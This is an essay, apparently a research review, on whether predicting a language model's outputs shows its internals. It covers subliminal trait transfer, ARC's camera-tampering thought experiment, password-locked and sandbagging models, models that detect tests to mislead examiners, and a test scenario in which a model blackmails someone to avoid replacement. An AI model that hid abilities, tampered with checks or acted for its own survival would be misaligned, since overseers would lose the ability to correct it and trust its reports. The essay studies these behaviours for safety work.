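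A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated outputs. Both weights start at zero. The model's score for "cat" is u, and its score for the number 7 is u + v. Training one copy, the teacher, to favor "cat" raises u to 1, which also raises its score for 7 to 1. A second copy, the student, starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to match the teacher's score for 7. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student's score for "cat" is now 0.5, half the teacher's, even though it was never trained on cats.

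A student with a different internal arrangement wouldn't reliably pick up the trait. If its score for 7 were v − u, copying the teacher would push u down to −0.5 and lower the student's score for "cat". If u had no effect on its score for 7, its score for "cat" wouldn't change. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the student must share the structures that turn the teacher's bias into shifts in the teacher's output, or training on those shifts won't produce the same bias in the student.

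The argument extends to real networks if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and J a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then shift by JΔ. If the student starts from the same weights and training penalises the squared difference in outputs, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of JᵀJΔ with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative, so the student's first step can't go against the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and the dot product could have either sign.

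Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that some transfer occurs between models without a shared starting point. Earlier experiments had suggested that a shared start was essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that OLMo and Qwen, two models from different families, did not pick up preferences for cats, dogs or tigers from each other's numbers. The table shows Tang, Anand and Paulo's results for small models called Pythia. A run counts as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in a control group.

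| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

So the transfer is far stronger and more reliable when the teacher and student share a starting point, but this isn't strictly necessary. The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only about 13% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. They found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on,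 though Tang and colleagues did find some in Pythia.

The numbers' frequencies carry at least part of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, with probabilities matching how often the teacher had started a list with each number. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference they got from the real lists, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. A person could count how often each number appears but wouldn't connect those counts with an animal.

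Ordinary sentences can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to reword sentences without changing their meaning. Training on the reworded sentences increased student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that abilities can spread this way too. Its teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network and passed that skill to a student through 11,000 answers to unrelated requests.

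These results support Turner's suspicion that a model's precise logits reveal something about its internals even if its text looks innocuous. A predictor that gets the teacher's number frequencies right has reproduced a trace of the teacher's preference for cats, but a person with a perfect table of those frequencies wouldn't suspect that the trace was there. To interpret it, they would need a tool such as a copy of the starting model, which they could train on the numbers and then ask about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait by examining how the training changed the student's weights.

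Full next-token distributions can make a trait much easier to see. Tang and colleagues also trained students on all of a teacher's probabilities, using text that didn't mention the animal. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher was more than a hundred times as likely as the original model to have a bear-related token among its ten most likely next tokens. When the researchers left animal names out of the training, the transfer fell sharply. An examiner who compared the teacher's full distributions with the original model's could notice the bear-related tokens directly, which supports Turner's proposal to score whole distributions.

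### One prediction, two mechanisms

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The model predicts the same picture of the diamond whether guards keep thieves out or a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it. Someone who correctly forecasts the model's output knows that the picture will show the diamond, but doesn't know whether the diamond will be safe.

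This matters when people use such a model to choose what to do. If they look for plans that lead to good pictures, and tampering with the cameras is easier than guarding the diamond, they will tend to get plans that tamper. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano asks whether one could always tell a safe diamond from a faked picture by examining the model's computation. These are such different reasons for the same prediction that they ought to leave different traces inside the model. Christiano hoped the answer was yes but wasn't confident, and he used prime numbers to explain his doubt.

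The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. You pick a smaller number a, multiply n copies of it together, and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. The number 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and nearly all other numbers fail for some choice. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than one of its prime factors, all happen to divide 560.

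Passing the test corresponds to the good picture, being prime to the diamond being safe, and being a Carmichael number to tampering. Someone can correctly predict that 561 will pass and still be wrong about why. In this case, a better test shows that 561 isn't prime. If n is prime and you keep halving the exponent, starting from aⁿ⁻¹, the first remainder on division by n that isn't 1, if there is one, must be n − 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the exponents 560 and 280 leave 1, but 140 leaves 67.

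Mathematicians had the Fermat test for primes long before they had a good way to detect Carmichael numbers, which are composite but can pass it. Christiano worries that training might similarly find a model that predicts well even though no one has a method for distinguishing the different reasons behind its predictions. He knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently, but he considered this weak evidence that no such pair exists, because that claim is so sweeping. He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

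If the mechanisms can't be distinguished, no efficient procedure would produce the right answer, so neither examining the model's internals nor training it to answer questions honestly would help. In a sense, the model itself wouldn't contain the knowledge of whether the diamond was safe. People could still try to make fooling the cameras harder than stopping thieves, though Christiano found it frightening to depend on that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses training a detector for catastrophic outputs and raises a similar concern, that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

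### Would enough other outputs show everything?

A defender of prediction can reply that most of these hidden facts concern what the model would output in other circumstances. The special treatment of Anthropic researchers appears when a prompt mentions Anthropic. The suppressed Korean comes back after more training, and the late o3's interest in its grader appears after training on the right documents. Someone who could predict a model's outputs on every prompt, and after every possible course of training, would find all of this.

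The reply is right about behaviour that depends only on the prompt. The complete table of the model's outputs contains the answer, and the auditors had to find the right row. But for relearning, accepting the reply means giving up the original claim. The two networks that multiply by 6 have identical tables and still learn at different speeds, so the predictor needs another complete table for the model after each possible course of training. If a course consists of ten texts chosen in order from a collection of a million, there are 10⁶⁰ possible courses. Turner's test doesn't sample any of these further tables, except when a developer makes forecasts for a modified version of an earlier model.

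The reply also makes hidden abilities a matter of degree, because almost any model can learn Korean with enough training. The formerly bilingual model just learns it much faster than a model that never knew it. Predicting that difference requires forecasts for both models.

The reply works least well for the diamond. If the tampering is good enough, the model predicts the same pictures from every camera as it would if the diamond were safe, so the pictures can't show whether it is. Changing the plan might help. If the plan tampers with only half of the cameras, the model should predict pictures that contradict each other. If a plan protects the diamond with guards instead, halving the guards should still give pictures that agree, because the diamond is either there or gone. But a plan that hires someone else to tamper with the cameras is harder to halve. One could also train the model to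 answer whether the diamond is still there, but Christiano fears that this training would fail.

### Why training reveals abilities better than aims

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argues that further training is a fairly reliable way to learn a model's capabilities, but not its goals. He has in mind a model that detects tests and tries to mislead the people running them.

Suppose such a model hides its knowledge of biological weapons. Examiners collect questions on the subject, train the model on the correct answers to half of them, and test it on the rest. During training, every wrong answer produces a high loss, which pushes the model to use that knowledge. To keep hiding it, the model would have to control how training changes its own weights. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking and thinks it would be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

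If the model instead pretends to share its developers' aims, examiners can train it on examples of good conduct, but it already behaves well when tested, so its loss is low and training has little to correct. A comment on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* contrasts this with a model that acts incapable, which gets a high loss. Training a model to do something also shows only that it can do it, not whether it would have done it without that training.

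Even for abilities, the method needs correct answers to train on. If nobody can write them, examiners have to use reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer to reward. Hubinger suggests starting with whatever weaker examples people can write, then using rewards to improve on them.

Experiments support the part of his argument about abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities completely, and sometimes restored others locked with a different password. In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. But this sometimes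 improved models that weren't hiding anything too, and auditors who could use training still classified only two of the five correctly. Training therefore restores a hidden ability more reliably than it proves that a model was hiding one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to need a password may reveal their abilities more easily than models that hide them for their own reasons.

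The o3 experiments are a partial exception to Hubinger's argument, since they used training to learn about a motive. The documents described what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted, and never how a model should respond, so Højmark and colleagues were not training in the behaviour they wanted to measure. But they had to know which motives to compare. If a model had a motive nobody had thought of and ignored both authorities, its two copies would behave alike. The two copies of a model that just wrote code the way it always had would also behave alike, so comparing copies would not distinguish these cases.

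## Does knowing each next token tell us what a model does over a long run?

Each question in Turner's test covers a single token, but a model's reply can run to thousands. In principle, next-token probabilities are enough to work out the probability of a long reply. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In the earlier example, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" with probability 0.44, and then "the" with probability 0.77, so the probability that it writes "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Someone who had the exact next-token distribution after every possible text could calculate the probability of any longer text. They could also calculate the probability of any outcome, such as the model giving bad medical advice somewhere in a long conversation, by adding up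 the probabilities of all the texts in which it happens.

In practice, forecasts are never exact, and there are far too many texts to add up.

### How small errors add up

The KL divergence of a forecast for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof using the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token, it adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. The forecast then gives the target model's texts, on geometric average, about 1/22,000 of their true probability.

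In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in a real model. They compared the model with a copy that saved memory by keeping only part of its stored record of the text so far. The copy was off by about 0.023 nats per token, so on average it gave each of the original's tokens about 98% of the probability the original gave it. After 250 tokens the total was about 6 nats, which made the copy about 400 times less likely than the original to produce the same text. On programming tasks, a score for overlap with the right answer stayed above 75% of its normal level, but the share of answers in a valid format fell almost to zero.

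A large total error doesn't always matter. Suppose the target model chooses between "big" and "large" with equal probability, but the forecast gives "big" a 60% chance. Each such choice adds about 0.02 nats of error, so 500 of them add about 10 nats, even though the choice of word doesn't affect the meaning of the text.

Other small errors matter a lot. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning its task at each token, but the forecast gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. The forecast is off by only 0.0014 nats per token, far below the tolerance of 0.05 nats in the earlier examples. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the agent has a 63% chance of abandoning the task, whereas the forecast implies 10%.

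Ruling out mistakes like this requires a tiny prediction error. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews two standard results that together guarantee that if the divergence over the whole text is D nats, the forecast probability of any outcome is off by at most √(D/2). To keep that bound within ten percentage points, D can't exceed 0.02 nats, which over 10,000 tokens allows an average of two millionths of a nat per token. That is a hundredth of the smallest shift that Felicio attributes to rounding logits in spread-out distributions, and no realistic prediction test could be so strict.

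The average in the chain rule must also be taken over texts that the target produces. By the 500th token of a reply, the target is continuing a prompt plus 499 tokens of its own. A test prompt such as "In the year 2042, humans finally" contains nothing the target wrote, so a predictor could do well on hundreds of such prompts and still do badly in the middle of a long reply. An examiner can fix this by having the target write long texts and testing the predictor's forecasts at random points in them.

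Errors can also compound when a predictor simulates a long reply, because each wrong token becomes part of the text that the next forecast has to continue. This can lead the simulation to text the target would never write. Language models had the same problem when predicting human writing. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the models of the time produced increasingly random text the longer they wrote, and proved that a small average error on human text does little to limit this. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that for most tasks an error matters only once the text has a wrong meaning from which the right one can't be recovered.

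### Knowing the steps but not the outcome

Even if every next-token forecast is perfect, it can be impossible to calculate the probability that a whole text will have some property. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text ending in the word "love". To get that probability exactly, you have to add up the probabilities of every text that ends that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹ such texts that are 20 tokens long.

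A cleverer method might avoid the sum in some cases, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no efficient method works for every model unless a whole class of counting problems thought to be intractable is easy. The paper describes a model that first writes a series of random 0s and 1s, like coin tosses, then checks whether they satisfy a logical formula, such as "the first or second digit is 1, and the first digit is 0 or the third is 1". If they do, the text ends there; otherwise, the model writes one more token before ending.

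Every next-token distribution here is easy to calculate, because the digits have equal probabilities and checking a formula against given digits is quick. But the probability that the text ends right after the digits is the share of all possible series that satisfy the formula. For the formula above, 4 of the 8 series do, so the probability is 0.5. With 100 digits there are about 10³⁰ series, and nobody knows a fast way to count the ones that satisfy a complicated formula.

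Sampling avoids much of this difficulty. Anyone who can forecast each token can pick one at random according to the forecast probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. With 10,000 sampled texts, they will usually estimate the share to within one percentage point. But if only one series in 10³⁰ satisfies the formula, they will almost certainly never see it. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) instead proposes getting approximate answers from a simpler statistical model that replaces the language model and lets a computer add up the probabilities of its continuations.

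Sampling is also of little use to people who forecast by hand, because the few hundred predictions in Turner's test would simulate only one reply of a few paragraphs.

Sometimes it is easier to know the outcome of a long run than to predict each token. Arnon and colleagues discuss texts that consist of a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can easily write such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Anyone who reads the program knows that the factors will be correct, but they would have to factor the number to predict the first digit of a factor from the number alone.

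### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes conversations between two copies of the model. Researchers gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or near-empty messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

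Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and wrote that it was unexpected and that nobody had trained the model to do it. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where it had a specific task, sometimes a harmful one. But a small change in the set-up could prevent it. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began.

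Nothing in a typical single reply from Claude would lead a reader to expect this. A common explanation, which Scott Alexander set out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that repetition amplifies a slight bias. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message it answers, nobody would notice in one exchange, but after 30 turns the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive as at the start. This is plausible, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) still describes the phenomenon as poorly understood.

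Another theory is that long conversations push models back towards the way they wrote before developers trained them as assistants. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tested this on versions of the open model OLMo saved at different stages of training. After training on example answers, copies of the model repeated polite phrases word for word. Late in reinforcement learning, most of their conversations ended in short meditative messages. This suggests that the later training affects how the conversations end, although the experiment used only five conversations per version.

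The same post reports that GPT-5.2 tends to end up designing systems and procedures. In one conversation, the opening prompt gave copies of the model complete freedom, but they also had standing instructions not to design frameworks or decision trees. By turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure anyway.

Ko and Geiping found more systematic evidence that models have characteristic end states. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and style. Different models began the debates with similar replies, but each model's final replies formed a separate cluster and were closer to each other than to the nearest other model's cluster. Repeating some debates gave similar results. So people can partly predict how such conversations will end, but Ko and Geiping found the pattern by running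 the conversations.

One model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to the next model's. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic when copies of various Claude models talk freely. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was consciousness, in about 72% of conversations, and for Opus 4.6 it was whether their own behaviour was a performance, in 46%. According to *Section 7* of the same notes, Mythos Preview's conversations were most often about uncertainty, and 55% ended in coherent loops rather than bliss or strings of emojis. Some models still fall into the spiritual pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Gemini, a DeepSeek and a Qwen model all reached it within the first half of a conversation and stayed there.

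### Why one chain of thought misleads

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, which may differ each time it answers the same prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain isn't enough to understand such a model. They couldn't calculate the probability of every possible chain, so they resampled. They cut a chain off just before a particular sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the outcomes with those when the sentence was kept.

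Macar and colleagues used a test in which a model, working as an agent, can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Some chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers resampled until the idea was gone from the whole chain, which took one to four attempts, the model's decisions hardly changed, although anyone who read the original chain would probably conclude that the model blackmailed people in order to survive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the sentences about survival don't drive the decision, but a wish to survive could still affect it without appearing in the text.

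Macar and colleagues also studied hints that a model uses but doesn't mention. They told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 questions where this made the model choose that answer more often. For each question, they took a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint, gave the first part of it to the same model without the hint, and had the model finish. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen the hint. Someone who forecast each token correctly would forecast this lower rate, but might well not realise that it led to wrong answers.

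Editing chains by hand was much less informative. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on blackmail, whereas sentences with the same meaning that the model wrote itself sometimes eliminated it. Apparently, we can't learn much about how a model responds to its own text from how it responds to text it would never have written.

Resampling takes a lot of compute because every test requires many long runs. Levy and colleagues designed their forecasters partly to avoid those runs. When they removed the chain of thought from the input, the forecasts got worse, so a single chain contains information about what the model would do on other runs. They also adapted one forecaster to predict whether the target model had relied on a user's hint.

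### Forecasting agents over many steps

An agent's run may include hundreds of actions, such as searching files or sending messages, and forecasting each one is probably hopeless. Forecasting whether the run will succeed is easier. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represented each run as a path through a space of actions and results, and found that successful and failed runs of the same task took different paths. Simple classifiers trained on some runs of a task could tell which other runs had succeeded. Their scores reached 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every successful run ranks above every failed one.

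Gill and colleagues then trained a network that needs only a few example runs and works on new tasks and models. It often made confident forecasts long before a run ended. Using it to stop unpromising runs early while training an agent saved up to 47.3% of the computation without much loss of performance.

These forecasters learn from earlier runs of the agent and need part of the new run as input. They predict success at a known task, which happens often enough to learn from examples. A dangerous action that no earlier run contained would be much harder to forecast this way.

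### Would developers notice the danger?

Turner thought it relatively unlikely that developers would understand the important parts of a model and still miss that it becomes dangerous while generating text. The Claude conversations surprised Anthropic, which had built the model, but they aren't a clear counterexample. Anthropic couldn't have passed Turner's test, so it may not have understood the important parts well enough. The conversations were also easy to check. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, one of the researchers described a "surreal night" reading transcripts that nearly all followed the same pattern. Developers who run their model in enough different settings will find patterns this common, whether or not they can predict its tokens.

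Turner's view is less convincing for dangers that are rare or take a long time to develop. Developers might know that each reply is slightly warmer than the message before it and never think to have two copies talk to each other for 30 turns. Even if they do, Pachet and Roy's result means that developers may have no feasible way to calculate the outcome, and a rare outcome might not appear in the runs they can do. The risk grows as agents work for longer and talk to other agents, because a small tendency can build up over more steps.

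An examiner could test for this by asking developers to forecast outcomes as well as tokens. For example, before anyone connects two copies of a new model, its developers could write down what the copies will be talking about after 30 turns and how often each topic will come up.

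## Does it help to predict the effects of internal changes, or to predict from activations?

The prediction tests described so far don't alter the target model's internals. In his exchange with Hubinger, Turner suggested a harder test, in which developers also forecast what the model will output after an examiner edits its activations. The examiner could set the output of some attention heads to zero, swap in activations from another prompt, or add a vector to the activations. Turner thought that knowing web statistics wouldn't be enough to make these predictions. Someone who has read a lot of web text knows how a sentence usually continues, but not how GPT-4 would continue it with part of the network switched off.

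Researchers have also trained other networks to predict or describe a target model from its activations. This uses more information than the outputs alone, but some facts about a network only show up when you change something inside it, which this method doesn't do.

### Watching a network and changing it

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing that people who take a drug recover more often doesn't tell you what would happen if you gave it to everyone, since healthier people may be more likely to take it. Knowing what would happen on average still doesn't tell you whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug. The survey *Causal Inference* (2025) makes the general point that conclusions about interventions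 need assumptions that purely statistical conclusions don't.

The same problem arises in tiny circuits. Suppose two circuits each take two inputs, a and b, which can be 0 or 1, and output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each also stores a copy of a in an internal value, h. The first circuit calculates its output from h and b, while the second calculates it from a and b and never uses h.

If you recorded the inputs, h and the output for all four input combinations, the two circuits' records would be identical. But if you set h to 0 while both inputs are 1, the first circuit outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1. A probe could read a from h perfectly in both circuits, even though h doesn't affect the second circuit's output.

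This gap is much easier to close for a network than for a patient. According to *3 Layer Causal Hierarchy*, answering questions about what would have happened in a particular case requires equations that describe how the system works. Anyone with a network's weights has those equations and can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. The team can't do this in a prediction test, so it has to know the result some other way.

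### Forecasting the result of an edit

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so an examiner could switch off about 2 × 10⁴³ different combinations of them. A team can't memorise that many results, so it would have to know roughly what the heads do. But if most edits hardly change the output, a team could do well by always predicting no change. The examiner should include many edits that do change the output, and compare the team's predictions with a constant prediction of no change.

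General knowledge also helps more than Turner's remark suggests. Suppose the examiner runs a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaces some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Anyone who knows geography can guess that the model will answer either France or Italy, but telling which requires knowledge of the model, because the answer depends on where in the network the examiner replaces the activations.

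Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained networks to make such forecasts. They replaced the target's activations at one token, in about a quarter of its layers, and recorded whether its answer changed and what it became. They chose the cases so that about half of the replacements changed the answer. The predictor received the prompt, the location of the replacement and the inserted activation. The table shows how often it correctly predicted both whether the answer changed and what the answer was.

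| Predictor | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, trained to forecast edits | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The same, without seeing the inserted activation | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, trained to forecast edits | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| Copy of the target, without this training | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own internals. But a copy of the target that couldn't see the inserted activation still predicted better than the other model, which could. This is plausibly because the copy can work out what the target would answer without any edit, which is the correct prediction in about half the cases. If so, much of the copy's advantage comes from answering as the target normally would, rather than from knowing what the edit does.

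On a related task, the predictor had to predict how removing a hint from a question would change the target's answer. Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. It was right about itself 62.7% of the time and about Llama 33.1% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 14.6% of the time and about itself 18.2% of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues still interpret this as privileged access, because each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other.

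A person would more likely predict an edit's effects by studying the network's connections. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour.

### Scrambling everything that shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation of a network instead of one edit at a time. The explanation is a claim about which internal values matter for some behaviour, and which facts about the input each value depends on. The tester replaces each internal value with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

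Suppose someone claims that in the circuits above, a affects the output only through h. Then any direct connection from a to the output shouldn't matter, so the tester feeds that connection the value of a from a random input. The claim fails in the second circuit, where this changes a correct output of 1 to 0 about half the time. It passes in the first circuit, which has no direct connection.

Hubinger discussed causal scrubbing in his 2023 post as a possible test of understanding. He objected mainly that it shows only that the parts named in an explanation are sufficient for the behaviour, not that they are necessary. If someone claimed that the whole model matters for every behaviour, no two inputs would count as equivalent, so the tester couldn't scramble anything. The explanation would then pass without describing how the model works.

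One reader replied that Redwood was experimenting with explanations found by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, and that this partly addressed necessity but didn't deal with every concern. A simple improvement would be to measure how much of the network an explanation allows the tester to scramble. An explanation that still holds when the tester scrambles 99% of the network is far more informative than one that holds at 1%.

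Causal scrubbing also needs a collection of inputs to draw from. If a hidden trigger never appears in that collection, an explanation that ignores it will pass. Hubinger thought using the model's entire training data would help a lot, but the score would still be an average, and he wanted worst-case guarantees.

### How any network can match any algorithm

Another approach, causal abstraction, compares a network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. For example, the algorithm might add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. For 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If you use that 9 as the intermediate sum in the first calculation, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works the same way should also answer 12 when you make the equivalent swap in its activations. Interchange-intervention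 accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Researchers first have to find where the network stores the intermediate sum. It is rarely in a single neuron, so they train an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap a few of those coordinates and convert the result back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

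Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such limit, passing the test is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Under fairly weak conditions, a complicated enough map can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some setting of the activations leads to each possible output. The map can then do the computation credited to the network, by identifying the input from the activations, computing what the algorithm would do, and choosing activations that make the network output the right answer.

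This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the task is to name the recipient. They fitted non-linear maps to untrained language models with random weights and reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They also got near-perfect matches for trained models too small to do the task.

Limiting the test to linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that appear to break this assumption, but says that nobody has found a clear case in a large pretrained language model where a value that affects the output is stored non-linearly. So the assumption seems reasonable for now, although researchers who mostly search with linear tools would probably miss such a case.

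Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match gets simpler as a model trains. A match with a simple map is therefore better evidence than one with a complicated map, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Turner's version of the test avoids most of this difficulty. The examiner chooses an edit to the network's activations, such as switching off a particular attention head. The team commits to a prediction of the effect before anyone makes the edit, so the team can't fit a convenient map afterwards.

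### Networks that read activations

Several groups have trained networks that take a target model's activations as input and predict something about the target, usually in words. I'll call these networks readers. They differ mainly in what they are trained to predict.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder and a decoder to predict upcoming text from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran Llama on 32 tokens from a web page and took the activations for the last 16. The encoder reduced each token's activations to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. The decoder, a slightly modified copy of Llama, had to predict the page's next 16 tokens from these concepts. Afterwards they trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user.

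They then tricked Llama into giving harmful instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. When they asked the reader what Llama was thinking about, it mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time. Asking Llama itself, or using an earlier kind of reader without the list of concepts, revealed the act less than 30% of the time. In another test, they gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a maths question. When asked later how it had reached the answer, Llama usually made up a clever method, while the readers often revealed the shortcut.

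Huang and colleagues write of such assistants that "competence implies understanding", because an assistant that succeeds must have learned something true about the target's internals. This is like Turner's hunch, with a network in place of the developers. But Huang and colleagues' results show that better prediction doesn't automatically produce something people can understand. They expected better results from training the decoder to match Llama's probabilities instead of the actual text, but the results were slightly worse, and the concepts stopped becoming more interpretable sooner. In some runs, the concepts became no more interpretable while the decoder's predictions kept improving, until the researchers added a separate training term to keep more concepts in use.

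*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a wider mix of training tasks. The reader was trained to answer questions about instructions the target had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given. It was trained on about a million examples from an ordinary model, then tested on versions of that model that had been further trained to keep a secret.

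In one test, the target gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. In another, the target followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the reader identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four such tasks, the reader matched or beat every other method, including those that only used prompts. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the reader often guesses wrong, answers even when it has little information, and reveals nothing about the mechanism behind its answers.

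Both of these readers need training examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by making the activation itself the thing to predict. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second network, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Both start as copies of the target, and training rewards them when the recovered activation is close to the original. The score is

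1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

The score is 0 if the description allows no better a reconstruction than using the average, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. After a first stage of training on summaries written by another model, the score was 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the message contained a plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such data.

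Researchers can also test a description by editing it, changing the model's activations to match, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers while a user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers much more often. These interventions are better evidence than the description alone, although the original behaviour depended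 on small details of the set-up.

### Does the description come from the activations?

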